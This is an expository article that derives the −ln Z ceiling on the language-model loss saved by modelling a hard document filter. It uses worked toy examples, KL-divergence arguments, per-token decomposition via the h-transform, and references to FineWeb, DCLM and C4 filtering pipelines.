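# How much language-model loss could be saved by modelling a hard corpus filter

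## Language-model loss and the filtering of web text

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given the pieces before it. Its developers train it mostly on text from a large crawl of the web, after discarding the pages they consider useless or harmful. The model therefore learns to predict filtered text, and the filtering creates a regularity of its own. If the filter removes all pages of some kind, a predictor that assigns them no probability can assign more to the pages that remain.

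Suppose a filter accepts or rejects each document as a whole, and a random document from the crawl passes with probability Z. Modelling the filter can then lower the total loss on a document by at most −ln Z, however long the document is. If one document in a hundred passes, the most it can save is 4.6 nats per document.

### Tokens, likelihood and loss

A language model works on tokens, which are typically words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Pretraining, the first stage of training, compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows at each position in real text, and adjusts the network's weights to make that token more probable. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Large Language Models*, a chapter of their textbook, call the method self-supervised because the next word in the corpus serves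 as the correct answer, so nobody has to label the text.

The loss at one position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that appeared there. The loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for 1/2 and 6.9 for 1/1000. These values use natural logarithms, so they are in nats, and 1 nat is about 1.44 bits (McAllester, 2023, *Some Information Theory*).

Losses at single positions add up to a statement about the whole document. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a text is the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on to the end. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

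ln P(w₁ … wₙ) = ln P(w₁) + ln P(w₂ | w₁) + … + ln P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The left side is the document's log-likelihood. The per-token loss is the negative of this divided by the number of tokens. The sum is exact because the model gets the true preceding text at each position, regardless of its earlier predictions.

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, calculate the probability of a sentence from a corpus of questions about Berkeley restaurants, using a simple model that predicts each word from the one before it. The probabilities below are theirs, and the losses are calculated from them.

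| Prediction | Probability | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| "I" at the start | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| "want" after "I" | 0.33 | 1.11 |
| "English" after "want" | 0.0011 | 6.81 |
| "food" after "English" | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| end of sentence after "food" | 0.68 | 0.39 |

The sentence has a probability of about 0.000031, so its total loss is 10.39 nats, or 2.08 nats per prediction. Two thirds of that loss comes from the word "English", which is surprising because people in Berkeley rarely asked for English food.

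Whole-document probabilities depend on the last row, the prediction of where the text ends. Jurafsky and Martin note that without this prediction, the probabilities of all one-word sentences would sum to one, as would those of all two-word sentences, and so on for every length. Predicting the end gives a single distribution over texts of all lengths, so each document has a definite probability of being drawn.

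Many papers report perplexity instead of loss. Perplexity is the exponential of the per-token loss, so both depend on how the tokenizer splits the text. A limit in nats per document does not depend on the tokenizer unless it is divided by a token count.

To judge a predictor one averages its loss over many documents. If documents follow a distribution q and the predictor assigns them probabilities m, the average loss per document is the cross-entropy of m on q:

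H(q, m) = −Σ q(d) ln m(d)

The sum runs over all possible documents d. A predictor that assigns exactly the true probabilities has a cross-entropy equal to the entropy of q, written H(q), and no predictor can do better on average. Any other predictor pays an excess, and that excess is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler):

KL(q‖m) = H(q, m) − H(q) = Σ q(d) ln [q(d)/m(d)]

Jurafsky and Martin illustrate entropy with a horse race. Of eight horses, the first attracts half the bets, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, the fourth a sixteenth, and the last four a sixty-fourth each. The best code for reporting a bet needs 2 bits on average, while a code that treats all eight horses as equally likely needs 3. The extra 1 bit, or 0.69 nats, is the KL divergence from using the flat distribution when the bets follow the skewed one. If the bets were flat and the code were designed for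 the skewed distribution, the excess would be 1.25 bits, so KL divergence is not symmetrical. For filtered corpora, the first argument has to be the distribution of the text that passed the filter, because the loss is measured on that text.

### How a crawl becomes a corpus

Most builders of open corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of website snapshots that a non-profit has collected since 2007. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) and *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) document their pipelines in unusual detail, and the two are broadly similar.

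The first step is text extraction. The archive holds web pages as HTML, so a program has to extract the running text and leave out the menus and boilerplate. Both groups trained otherwise identical models on text from different extractors and got worse models from the ready-made text files that Common Crawl supplies. Li and colleagues apply their extractor to every page crawled before 2023 and filter nothing at this stage. They call the result a pool. More generally, the pool is the collection of documents before the filter is applied, and p(d) is the probability of drawing document d from it.

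The next step is to apply heuristic rules, some of them very crude. C4, an older and still widely used corpus, excludes any page that contains a word from a list of "bad words" or a curly bracket, which tends to be a sign of program code. Penedo and colleagues looked for rules more systematically. They computed over fifty statistics on a better and a worse sample of web text and set thresholds where the two samples differed. One of the resulting rules rejects a document if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation, and another rejects it if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters.

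Deduplication removes copies and near-copies. FineWeb's version breaks each document into overlapping five-word sequences, computes a set of hashes from them, groups documents that are about 75% similar or more, and keeps one document from each group at random. Whether a page survives therefore depends on the other pages in the crawl as well as its own text.

The last step in the more recent corpora is a quality classifier. Li and colleagues trained a small text classifier to separate good examples from random web pages, and kept the documents that scored above a cut-off. The good examples were instruction-and-answer data and popular posts from a forum where people explain things in simple terms. For FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues had a large language model grade 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, trained a smaller model to imitate the grades,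 and kept every document with a score of at least 3.

A classifier with a cut-off and the curly-bracket rule are both hard filters, because they accept or reject each whole document, with no weights in between. C4's cleaning process also deleted single lines that lacked a final punctuation mark, but this step is not a hard filter because it edits documents rather than selecting them.

For a hard filter the arithmetic is short. Let Z, the acceptance probability, be the chance that a document drawn at random from the pool passes. The documents that pass form the accepted corpus, and their distribution q is the pool's distribution with the rejected part cut out and the remainder scaled up to sum to one:

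q(d) = p(d)/Z if the filter accepts d, and q(d) = 0 if it rejects d

### Selection on the thing predicted

Statisticians have long studied the effects of training on non-random samples, mostly in supervised learning, where a model learns to predict a label y from an input x. In that setting, much selection is harmless.

Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, attaches to each example a variable s, equal to 1 if the example enters the training set and 0 if it does not. One of her illustrations is a model that predicts the side effects of a treatment from facts about the patient. Doctors do not treat people at random, so some kinds of patient will be over-represented in the records. But suppose the doctors chose only by facts that the records contain. Then, for patients with the same x, selection carries no further information about y:

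P(y | x, s = 1) = P(y | x)

The records misrepresent the mix of patients but preserve the relation between patient and side effect. Zadrozny tested the effect of such skew on a public dataset by making people under 30 nine times as likely to enter the training set as older people. The skew hurt logistic regression, which models P(y | x) directly, less as the sample grew. The error rate of naive Bayes, whose estimates also depend on the distribution of the inputs, rose with more skewed data.

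This situation, in which the inputs change but the relation of output to input does not, is called covariate shift. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) showed that maximum likelihood is still the best choice in large samples if the model is correctly specified. If it is not, it is better to weight each training example by the ratio of its input's frequency in the population to its frequency in the sample.

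If the records were instead selected by y, for example by including only patients who had complained of side effects, they would give a false P(y | x) for every kind of patient. Zadrozny distinguishes selection by the label alone, for which corrections exist, from selection that depends on both the input and the label. In the second case, she sees no hope of learning the original relation from the selected sample without also having the variables that controlled the selection.

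Language modelling is in the worse position because text has no separate labels. Each token is a target when the model predicts it and part of the input from then on, so a filter that selects text by its content also selects on the targets.

The second column below gives the probability of each document in an example pool of two-word documents. Of two possible filters, one bans the word "pills" and the other bans "cheap".

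| Document | Pool | Accepted if "pills" is banned | Accepted if "cheap" is banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| cheap pills | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| cheap tea | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0 |
| green pills | 0.05 | 0 | 0.125 |
| green tea | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.875 |

In the pool, "tea" follows "cheap" with probability 0.15/0.60, or 0.25. Under the ban on "pills", it follows with probability 1, so the right prediction from the same word has changed. The ban concerns only the second word, but it also changes the probabilities for the first. "Cheap" opens 60% of the pool's documents but only 30% of the accepted ones, because most documents that began with "cheap" continued with "pills" and were rejected.

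The ban on "cheap" is closer to the harmless case. Any text that starts with "green" is accepted, so "tea" follows "green" with probability 0.875 in both the pool and the accepted corpus. In supervised learning, with the first word given as input, the filter would therefore make no difference. But a language model also has to predict the first word, and the filter raises the probability of "green" from 0.40 to 1.

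A real filter affects both kinds of prediction. When a classifier scores a whole page, acceptance depends on tokens anywhere in it, so the filter can change the correct prediction at any position. It also changes the mix of subjects. Penedo and colleagues compared samples of FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu and found that the educational classifier strongly favoured pages on teaching, history and politics and reduced the share of pages on business, entertainment and travel.

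In the statistical literature, Zadrozny wants a model that is accurate for the whole population, and so treats the selected sample as a defect to correct. For the loss on accepted text, the aim is instead to predict the accepted documents, so q is the correct distribution and p is inaccurate.

### The two predictors

The possible saving is the difference in loss between two ideal predictors, neither limited by data or capacity, on documents drawn from the accepted corpus. The unfiltered predictor assigns each document its pool probability p(d). The conditioned predictor assigns q(d), the probability of the document given that it was accepted. The saving is the unfiltered predictor's loss minus the conditioned predictor's loss, measured in nats per document and per token.

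Averaged over accepted documents, the difference is KL(q‖p). With the ban on "pills", the unfiltered predictor has an average loss of 1.30 nats per document and the conditioned predictor has 0.61, a saving of 0.69. The saving is the same for each accepted document, −ln 0.5, because the ban accepts half of the pool. The loss on "cheap tea" falls from 1.90 nats to 1.20, and the loss on "green tea" falls from 1.05 to 0.36. No predictor can average less than 0.61 nats on these documents, because 0.61 is the entropy of q.

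A trained network can act as the conditioned predictor without containing separate models of the web and the filter, because maximum-likelihood training fits whatever corpus it is given. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "Chinese" occurs 400 times in a corpus of a million words, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of its probability is 0.0004, which may be a poor estimate for some other corpus. Similarly, a program that counts word pairs in documents that survived the ban on "pills" will find that "tea" always follows "cheap". Its counts give q, although its table has no entry for "pills" or for the ban.

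A large network trained only on accepted text can fit q in this direct way. It could also, in principle, combine something like general knowledge of web text with a representation of what gets rejected. Networks of the two kinds could assign identical probabilities to every document, in which case their losses would also be identical. "Modelling the filter" therefore refers to the difference between the unfiltered and the conditioned predictor, not to a known mechanism inside a network.

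Reweighting the accepted corpus cannot recover the unfiltered predictor. Zadrozny's correction weights each selected example by P(s = 1)/P(s = 1 | x), which requires every kind of example to have some chance of selection. A hard filter gives rejected documents no chance, so the accepted corpus contains no examples of them to reweight. Measuring the gap between the two predictors also requires text from the pool.

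## Why the gain cannot exceed the negative log of the acceptance probability

Let a(d) be 1 if the filter accepts document d and 0 if it rejects it. Then Z is the total pool probability of the accepted documents, and a single formula gives q for accepted and rejected documents alike:

Z = Σ p(d) a(d)

q(d) = p(d) a(d) / Z

For an accepted document a(d) = 1, so the gain in log-likelihood from conditioning is

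ln q(d) − ln p(d) = ln p(d) − ln Z − ln p(d) = −ln Z

The pool probability cancels, which means that the gain is the same for every accepted document. A rare page gains as much as a common one, and a page that barely clears a classifier's cut-off gains as much as one far above it. Length makes no difference to the total either, although it does determine how thinly the gain spreads over the tokens. Since all accepted documents gain the same amount, that amount is also the average:

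KL(q‖p) = −ln Z

Conditioning therefore multiplies the probability of each accepted document by 1/Z.

| Z | Growth in probability | Ceiling (nats) | Ceiling (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 10 times | 2.30 | 3.32 |
| 0.01 | 100 times | 4.61 | 6.64 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 times | 6.91 | 9.97 |

Because the ceiling is the negative log of Z, each halving of Z raises it by only 0.69 nats. A filter that keeps one document in a thousand is a hundred times as strict as one that keeps one in ten, but its ceiling is only three times as high. Even a filter that kept one document in a hundred billion would have a ceiling of 25.3 nats.

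No predictor has a lower average loss on accepted documents than the conditioned one, so none can average a gain of more than −ln Z. A predictor can gain more than that on a particular document. For example, a network that had memorised one web page might give it a probability thousands of times higher than q does, but it would have to give other documents less probability, which would lower its average gain.

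### When acceptance depends on more than the text

The derivation so far assumes that the text alone determines whether a document passes. Pipelines can also reject a page for its web address, for something in the raw HTML that text extraction removes, or by chance. A model given only the text cannot reconstruct such a decision. For instance, the same article may appear at two addresses, only one of which is on a blocklist.

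In that case a(d) is a probability. It is the chance that a document with text d passes, and it can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The formulas for Z and q stay as they were (they are now Bayes' rule), but the gain has an extra term:

ln q(d) − ln p(d) = ln a(d) − ln Z

A probability is at most 1, so ln a(d) is at most 0, and the gain is at most −ln Z. The bound can also be proved without logarithms, because the chance that a draw from the pool is document d and also passes cannot exceed the chance that it is document d. Dividing both chances by Z gives q(d) ≤ p(d)/Z. This argument does not depend on how the filter works, so the same limit applies to learning any fact that had probability Z beforehand.

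Suppose the filter accepts each document in 10% of a pool with probability 0.8, and each document in the other 90% with probability 0.02. Then Z = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.098, and the ceiling is −ln Z = 2.32 nats.

| Kind of text | Share of pool | Chance of passing | Share of accepted corpus | Gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.816 | 2.10 |
| Disfavoured | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.184 | −1.59 |

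The average gain on accepted documents is 0.816 × 2.10 − 0.184 × 1.59, or about 1.42 nats, which is 61% of the ceiling. Nearly a fifth of the accepted documents have a negative gain, because they were unlikely to pass and a predictor conditioned only on acceptance shifts probability towards the kind the filter favours. In general, a document's gain is positive if its own chance of passing is higher than Z and negative if it is lower.

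A low acceptance probability allows a large average gain but does not guarantee one. The average gain is a KL divergence, so it cannot be negative, but it can be zero. If someone keeps a random tenth of the pool, a(d) is 0.1 for every document, so Z is also 0.1 and the ceiling is 2.30 nats. The gain is still zero, because the accepted corpus has the same distribution as the pool.

In the example with two kinds of text, the average gain of 1.42 nats is 0.90 nats below the ceiling of 2.32. Suppose that the text and the address together determine whether a page passes. A model that predicted both would face a hard filter again, and would gain exactly 2.32 nats on every accepted pair. The online notes *Kullback-Leibler Divergence* give a chain rule that splits the divergence for a pair into a term for the first member and a term for the second given the first. Here the text contributes 1.42 nats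 on average and the address, given the text, contributes 0.90. The address term is only 0.22 nats (−ln 0.8) for favoured text, because most addresses let it through, but 3.91 nats for disfavoured text, because few do. A language model that predicts only the text cannot gain the 0.90 nats that come from predicting the address.

### How a yes-or-no answer can be worth 2.30 nats

A filter's yes-or-no decision carries at most one bit of information, or 0.69 nats, averaged over both answers. A single answer can carry much more if it is the unlikely one, so knowing the decision can save more than 0.69 nats on a document. *Information Measures for Discrete Systems*, a set of lecture slides by Chen, introduces the self-information of an event as the information gained by learning that it occurred, and requires it to be greater for less likely events. An event of probability Z has self-information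 −ln Z.

Suppose the predictor learns the filter's decision on each of 1,000 documents from a pool with Z = 0.1. About 100 pass, and learning this raises the log-likelihood of each by 2.30 nats, or 230 in total. The other 900 fail. Failure is the more likely outcome, so learning of it raises the log-likelihood of each by only −ln 0.9, or 0.105 nats, which adds 95. The total is 325 nats, or 0.325 per document, well below the limit of 0.69.

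This average is the entropy of the decision:

−Z ln Z − (1 − Z) ln(1 − Z)

The entropy of the accept/reject decision reaches its maximum of 0.69 nats when the acceptance probability Z is 0.5, and falls towards zero as the filter becomes stricter. At Z = 0.01 it is only 0.056 nats, although each accepted document gains 4.61 nats, because accepted documents make up a shrinking share of the pool.

The larger number is the relevant one for a language model's training loss, because developers train on the accepted documents and typically measure loss on held-out documents from the same corpus. The 900 rejected documents never enter the average. Using 0.69 as the ceiling would therefore underestimate it by a factor of more than three at Z = 0.1 and about ten at Z = 0.001.

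The filter's answer is useful even though it is "yes" for every document in the corpus. It does not help to tell one accepted document from another, but the unfiltered predictor assigns 90% of its probability to documents that will never appear. Knowing the answer makes it possible to move that probability to documents that can appear.

### What happens to rejected documents

In the count of 1,000 documents, the predictor was given each document's filter result. The conditioned predictor instead treats every document as having passed. It gives any document that a hard filter rejects a probability of 0, so that document's log-likelihood is minus infinity. The bound therefore limits the gain on an accepted document but not the loss on a rejected one. Likewise, KL(q‖p) is −ln Z, while KL(p‖q) is infinite for any hard filter that rejects some of the pool.

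The asymmetry arises because probabilities sum to one. Conditioning can raise the probability of accepted documents only by taking probability from rejected ones, and at Z = 0.1 there is enough to multiply the probability of each accepted document by ten. There is no similar limit on how far conditioning can reduce the probability of a rejected document. The same asymmetry holds for noisy filters. If Z is 0.1 and a text has a one-in-a-million chance of passing, conditioning lowers its log-likelihood by 11.5 nats.

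A predictor can avoid infinite losses on rejected documents while giving up very little of the gain. If it mixes the two distributions, with 99% of the weight on q and 1% on p, it loses only 4.61 nats on a rejected document relative to the unfiltered predictor. At Z = 0.1, its gain on an accepted document falls only from 2.303 nats to 2.294. So two predictors can have almost the same loss on accepted text even though one gives rejected text zero probability and the other makes it only a hundred times less likely. The ceiling is therefore a poor measure of how much filtering changes what a model would do with the kind of text the filter removed.

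### Conditioning as the smallest change

The equation KL(q‖p) = −ln Z is a standard fact of probability theory, where it usually appears with an event A in place of the filter:

−ln P(A) = KL(P given A ‖ P)

It belongs with a result about minimisation. Of all the distributions under which A is certain, the one that results from conditioning on A has the smallest KL divergence from the original. The general theory is in Csiszar (1975), *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*. Csiszar treated KL divergence, which he called I-divergence, as an analogue of squared distance. Given a distribution R and a convex set of distributions (one that contains every mixture of its members), he defined the I-projection of R as the member of the set with the smallest divergence from R. He then proved that a member Q at finite divergence from R is the I-projection exactly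 when every member P satisfies

KL(P‖R) ≥ KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖R)

When the two sides are equal, Csiszar calls this "an analogue of Pythagoras' theorem", with P, Q and R as the corners of a right-angled triangle.

His paper does not single out conditioning on an event, but the result follows as a special case. Take all the distributions that give probability 1 to the documents a hard filter accepts, and let r be any one of them. Wherever r is above zero, q(d) = p(d)/Z, so

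KL(r‖p) = Σ r(d) ln [r(d)/q(d)] + Σ r(d) ln [q(d)/p(d)] = KL(r‖q) − ln Z

The term KL(r‖q) is zero if r equals q and positive otherwise. The smallest possible divergence from the pool is therefore −ln Z, and only q attains it.

Here −ln Z is a minimum over the different corpora that one could assemble from accepted documents, whereas the earlier maximum was over different predictors of one corpus, q. In the pool of two-word documents, banning "pills" leaves "cheap tea" and "green tea" in the proportions 0.30 and 0.70, with a divergence from the pool of 0.69 nats. If an editor then rebalanced the corpus so that each made up half of it, the divergence would rise to 0.78 nats. A predictor that matched the new corpus would gain 0.78 nats on average, which exceeds −ln Z even though the editor used only accepted documents. The ceiling holds only if accepted documents keep their relative frequencies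 from the pool, so it does not cover corpora whose builders reweight or deduplicate them.

Conditioning is also the smallest change because it keeps the relative frequencies. Learning only that a document passed a hard filter gives no reason to revise the odds between two documents that would both pass. *Probabilistic Management of OCR Data using an RDBMS* (2011) applies this result to software that reads scanned text, which can output a probability distribution over the strings that the text might contain. The method retains a selection of these strings and keeps their probabilities in proportion, because this minimises the KL divergence from the original distribution. The paper gives the minimum as −log Z, where Z is the total probability of the selected strings. A document is also a string, so the same mathematics applies to a corpus filter.

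Other authors use the identity as a tool and say little about it. Yu (2022), in *The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory*, introduces it with "It is easily verified" and uses it to prove Cramér's theorem, which describes how quickly the average of independent draws becomes less likely to exceed a high threshold as the number of draws grows. The identity lets him replace the probability of a rare event with a divergence, which he can then bound. *Strictly Constrained Generative Modeling via Split Augmented Langevin Sampling* (2025) applies the minimisation result to generative models whose outputs must satisfy a constraint exactly. Its printed proof omits a logarithm and gives the minimum as P(A) instead of −ln P(A). That cannot be right, because making a rarer event certain would then require a smaller change to the distribution.

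Csiszar returned to conditioning in *Sanov property, generalized I-projection and a conditional limit theorem* (1984), whose theorem concerns a condition on a whole sample. Csiszar, Cover and Choi (1987) describe the theorem in *Conditional Limit Theorems under Markov Conditioning*. If the overall frequencies of many independent draws from a distribution are known to fall in some set, then any fixed number of those draws increasingly behave like independent draws from the I-projection on that set as the sample grows. For example, if someone rolls a fair die many times and reports that the average was at least 4.5, each roll had about a 35% chance of being a six and about a 5% chance of being a one. All six faces remain possible because the condition restricts only the average.

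A hard filter tests each document separately, so the accepted documents follow q exactly whatever the size of the corpus, and the bound on the gain does not depend on the limit theorem. The theorem would matter for a rule about the corpus as a whole, such as a minimum average quality score. Conditioning on such a rule would tilt the distribution towards high-scoring documents without excluding any document.

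### Assumptions behind the ceiling

The comparison assumes that the unfiltered predictor knows p exactly, but real networks always have some error. Training on accepted text can correct this error as well as teach the network the filter, so the total gain can exceed −ln Z. Suppose a poor model of the two-word pool gives "green tea" a probability of 0.10 when the true value is 0.35. A predictor that has learned the accepted corpus gives it 0.70, a gain of 1.95 nats. Only 0.69 of this comes from the ban on "pills", and the other 1.25 comes from correcting the model of the pool.

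The ceiling also assumes one decision per document. Several filters in a row count as one decision, because a document either passes all of them or is rejected. If a fifth of the pool passes a set of rules and a tenth of those documents then pass a classifier, Z is 0.02 and the ceiling is 3.91 nats, the sum of 1.61 for the rules and 2.30 for the classifier. If a filter instead tests each paragraph separately and half of all paragraphs pass, the ceiling is 0.69 nats per paragraph, so a page with 20 surviving paragraphs could gain up to 13.9 nats.

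Finally, the filter must leave accepted documents unaltered. Suppose 95% of pages end with the same line of links, and a cleaning program deletes every copy of this line. The program rejects nothing, so Z is 1 and the ceiling is zero. But the unfiltered predictor assigns a probability of only 0.05 to a page ending without the line. A predictor that models the cleaning assigns this ending a probability of 1, and so saves 3.0 nats on every document.

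## How the gain is spread over the tokens of a document

A language model's loss on a document is the sum of its losses on each token, so the gain of −ln Z is also a sum of positive and negative gains on single tokens. These depend on h(prefix), the probability that a pool document passes the filter given that it begins with that prefix. Before the first token the prefix is empty, so h equals Z. After the last token, which marks the end of the text, h is 1 for any document that a hard filter accepts.

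Of the pool documents that begin with a given prefix, a share p(w | prefix) continue with the token w, and a share h(prefix, w) of those pass. Dividing by h(prefix), the share of all documents with that prefix that pass, gives the conditioned predictor's probability for w:

q(w | prefix) = p(w | prefix) × h(prefix, w) / h(prefix)

*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves this formula for text that has to obey a formal grammar. The paper identifies it as a version of Doob's h-transform, a standard way to condition a random process on its eventual outcome. Taking logarithms gives the gain on a single token:

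gain at token t = ln h(w₁ … wₜ) − ln h(w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

A token gains if it makes acceptance more likely and loses if it makes acceptance less likely. When the gains are added up, each intermediate value of h appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so all of them cancel:

[ln h(w₁) − ln Z] + [ln h(w₁w₂) − ln h(w₁)] + … + [ln 1 − ln h(w₁ … wₙ₋₁)] = −ln Z

If acceptance also depends on something outside the text, the last value of h is a(d) instead of 1, and the total is ln a(d) − ln Z, as before.

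In the pool of two-word documents, the ban on "pills" gives Z = 0.5, so "cheap tea" and "green tea" each gain 0.69 nats in total. A document that begins with "cheap" passes with probability 0.25, so in "cheap tea" the first word loses 0.69 nats and the second gains 1.39. The probability is 0.875 for a document that begins with "green", so the two words of "green tea" gain 0.56 and 0.13 nats.

### Gains and losses on single tokens

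Suppose a fifth of the documents in a pool begin with a certain word, and 40% of these pass the filter. Only 2.5% of the other documents pass. Then Z = 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.1, and the ceiling is 2.303 nats.

| First word | Share of accepted corpus | Gain on first word (nats) | Gain on later tokens (nats) | Total (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The favoured word | 0.8 | 1.386 | 0.916 | 2.303 |
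| Any other word | 0.2 | −1.386 | 3.689 | 2.303 |
| Average | | 0.832 | 1.471 | 2.303 |

The favoured word multiplies the chance of acceptance by four, and any other word divides it by four. If an accepted document starts with an unpromising word, its remaining tokens have to make up for that drop, so together they gain more than the ceiling for the whole document.

The average gain on the first word is positive because four fifths of accepted documents begin with the favoured word. In the unfiltered pool only a fifth do, so the conditioned predictor would lose an average of 0.832 nats on the first word there.

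More generally, the expected gain on the next token of an accepted document is never negative, whatever the prefix. It equals the KL divergence of the conditioned predictor's next-token distribution from the unfiltered predictor's. It is zero only if every possible next token leaves h unchanged.

Large cumulative losses are also rare in the accepted corpus. The running total falls to −ln k only if h falls to Z/k. Even if every pool document reached such a prefix, only a share Z/k of the pool would pass. Accepted documents make up a share Z of the pool, so at most one in k of them can ever have a running total that low. A loss of 1.386 nats corresponds to k = 4, so at most a quarter of accepted documents can reach it, and in the example a fifth do.

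The expected gains are never negative and add up to −ln Z, so few positions can have a large one. With Z = 0.1, the expected gain can exceed 0.1 nats at no more than 23 positions, and 0.01 nats at no more than 230.

### Which tokens carry the gain

The largest changes in h come from tokens that reveal something the filter responds to, such as language, topic, register or formatting. The table below uses invented values to show how h might change over a page under an imaginary filter for educational text.

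| Next part of the page | h afterwards | Gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing yet) | 0.10 | |
| "Photosynthesis is" | 0.45 | 1.50 |
| "the process by which plants make sugar." | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| "Buy our grow lights today!" | 0.30 | −0.98 |
| The rest of the page, an ordinary lesson | 1.00 | 1.20 |

At any point in a document, the total gain over the remaining tokens is exactly −ln h(prefix), however many tokens remain. This is 0.22 nats when h is 0.8 and 0.01 nats when h is 0.99.

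Most of the gain from modelling a language filter probably comes early in a document. FineWeb's filter keeps a page only if a classifier scores it at least 0.65 for English. If this were the only rule and half of the pool were in English, modelling the filter would save about 0.69 nats on an English page, nearly all of it in the first few words.

Formatting rules place the gain on less obvious tokens. Under FineWeb's rule about punctuation at the ends of lines, a line break after a full stop raises h, and one in the middle of a phrase lowers it. If a corpus excludes very short documents, the gain falls on the early points where a document might have ended but continued.

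With a ban on a single character, such as C4's rule against curly brackets, a model can gain a little at every token that is not a bracket, because a bracket might have appeared there. When Penedo and colleagues added this rule to a crawl they had already filtered and deduplicated, it removed 2.8% of the tokens. If it removed a similar share of the documents, the total gain over a whole page would be at most about 0.03 nats.

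Quality classifiers respond to topic and style, and they make mistakes. According to its model card, Hugging Face's *FineWeb-Edu classifier* may overfit to academic-looking content. In the card's test results, nearly a quarter of the pages the classifier would keep were graded below 3 by the large language model whose grades it imitates. Since h is the chance of passing the actual classifier, an academic tone can raise h even on a page with no educational value.

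Where the gain falls also depends on how much of a page the classifier reads. Penedo and colleagues built the FineWeb-Edu classifier on Snowflake-arctic-embed-m, which reads at most 512 tokens. A member of the developers' organisation, replying to divonysus in *Documents in fineweb dataset may exceed max context length of this classifier*, said that they cut each page to the classifier's context length. The first 512 tokens therefore settle whether a FineWeb page enters FineWeb-Edu. After them h is exactly 0 or 1, so this stage of filtering provides no gain on later tokens. On a page of 2,048 tokens, that is roughly three quarters of the text (the classifier and the language model may split text into tokens differently). *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a set of English and French models, reports the same 512-token limit for its quality classifier.

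Li and colleagues' classifier for DCLM-Baseline, by contrast, scores single words and pairs of adjacent words, so evidence from anywhere on the page can affect the result. If a page is close to the cut-off, h can stay well below 1 until near the end.

Even so, the opening of a page is usually a good guide to the rest. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2024) found that a classifier could often identify which filtered corpus a text came from, even when the text was short. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that putting a quality score or topic label before each document did not noticeably speed up training, perhaps because a network can soon infer both from the text.

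An average over a long document can therefore hide a much larger gain at its start. Suppose that Z is 0.1 and that the first 20 tokens of a 1,000-token document raise h to 0.8. Those 20 tokens gain 2.08 nats in total, or 0.104 each. The other 980 gain 0.22 nats in total, or about 0.0002 each. The average over the whole document is 0.0023 nats per token.

### The same formula in controlled generation

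Researchers also use the formula to make a language model write text with a chosen property. Yang and Klein (*FUDGE*, 2021) trained a classifier to estimate, from an unfinished text, the chance that the finished text would have the property. At each step they multiplied the language model's next-token probabilities by the classifier's estimates and rescaled the products to sum to one. One of their tasks was to complete Shakespeare's couplets with a second line that rhymed, kept the metre and ended a sentence. The method succeeded in 44% of cases, compared with 21% for a model they fine-tuned for the task and 0% for the original model.

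The classifier has to look ahead. In a text about space, the method produced "mysterious ship", although "ship" was not on the list of space words that defined the topic, because the phrase made it easier to mention a listed word, "Earth", later. *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning* (2025), which uses the method to control the difficulty of a chatbot's language, notes that this need to look ahead makes ordinary text classifiers unsuitable.

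Hard masking, which removes the tokens that would make success impossible and scales up the probabilities of the others, gets only part of the gain. *Attention Meets Reachability* compares it with true conditioning. The two give the same probabilities only if all the remaining tokens are equally likely to lead to success. Under the ban on "pills", masking leaves the probabilities for the first word unchanged, because both "cheap" and "green" can still be followed by "tea". It then makes "tea" certain. The average gain on accepted documents is 0.51 nats, instead of the 0.69 from true conditioning, because masking still gives "cheap" too high a probability as the first word.

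Calculating h exactly is usually impossible for a large model because it requires summing over exponentially many possible continuations (*Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations*, 2025). That paper approximates the distribution of continuations with a hidden Markov model, a simpler model for which the sum is manageable. *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) also uses a hidden Markov model, for constraints with a nested structure.

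Yang and Klein's training method could be adapted to estimate the gain at each position for a corpus filter. They turned every prefix of a text into a training example and labelled it with the outcome for the whole text. Someone with access to the pool could run the filter on a sample of documents, label their prefixes the same way and train a classifier to predict whether the document passes. The change in the logarithm of the classifier's output from one token to the next would estimate the gain on that token.

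### Documents cut into windows

The total of −ln Z assumes that the predictor has all the earlier tokens of the document as context, but training uses windows of a fixed length. Penedo and colleagues gave their test models windows of 2,048 tokens. *Hubs or Fringes* (2026), a study of how to select training pages by their links, follows the standard DCLM setting of 2,049 tokens, which allows 2,048 predictions. Longer documents must be cut into pieces, and the model predicts each piece without the earlier ones as context.

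To find the ceiling for one piece, imagine cutting every document in the pool in the same way. Let Z′ be the share of all the resulting pieces that come from accepted documents, and let h(x) now be the chance that a piece with text x comes from an accepted document. By Bayes' rule,

gain on piece x = ln h(x) − ln Z′

Since h(x) is at most 1, the gain is at most −ln Z′. This limit applies to each piece separately, so a document cut into K pieces can gain up to K × (−ln Z′).

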